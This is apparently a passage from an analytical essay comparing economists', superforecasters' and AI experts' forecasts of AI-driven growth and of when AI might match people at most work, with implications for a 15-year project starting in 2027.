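Coey thinks economists and AI researchers differ largely because economists treat weak links as serious limits on growth. The survey supports this only in part. Economists mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres, but they most often cited slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and falling immigration, which have little to do with AI.

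More discussion may not resolve the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of Karger's co-authors work, ran a tournament in 2022 on risks to humanity, and then a follow-up in which 22 participants who disagreed about the danger from AI debated it at length. The two sides' views remained far apart.

### When AI might match people at most work

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive also vary, partly because they define it differently. Karger and colleagues cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, in which the median date for AI outperforming people at all tasks was 2047. That standard is demanding, because a single task that people still did better would delay the date. The researchers also answered before AI agents could do much useful work.

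The rapid scenario is closer to "most work", and its date is much nearer. Economists gave it a 14 percent chance of happening by the end of 2030, superforecasters gave it 13 percent, and half of the AI experts gave it between 5 and 20 percent. These numbers are not far from Ord's estimate of about one in five for transformative AI within five years.

Opinion may have changed since the survey closed in February 2026. In July, more than 200 researchers and executives signed a joint statement that AI could transform the economy significantly and rapidly, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI’s impact must be studied*. But the signatories commit to very little by saying "could", and the statement is no substitute for a new survey.

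A 15-year project that starts in 2027 ends in 2042. If AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the project will be no more than three years old. If that takes until 2047, the team will have had five years to see its results used.

Low growth forecasts should give that team little reassurance, because an economist can forecast nearly normal growth and still think there is a real chance that AI will overtake the project. Economists give the rapid scenario, which includes AI that finishes years of research in months or days, about a one in seven chance by the end of 2030. Even if it happens, they expect the economy to grow by only 3 or 4 percent a year.
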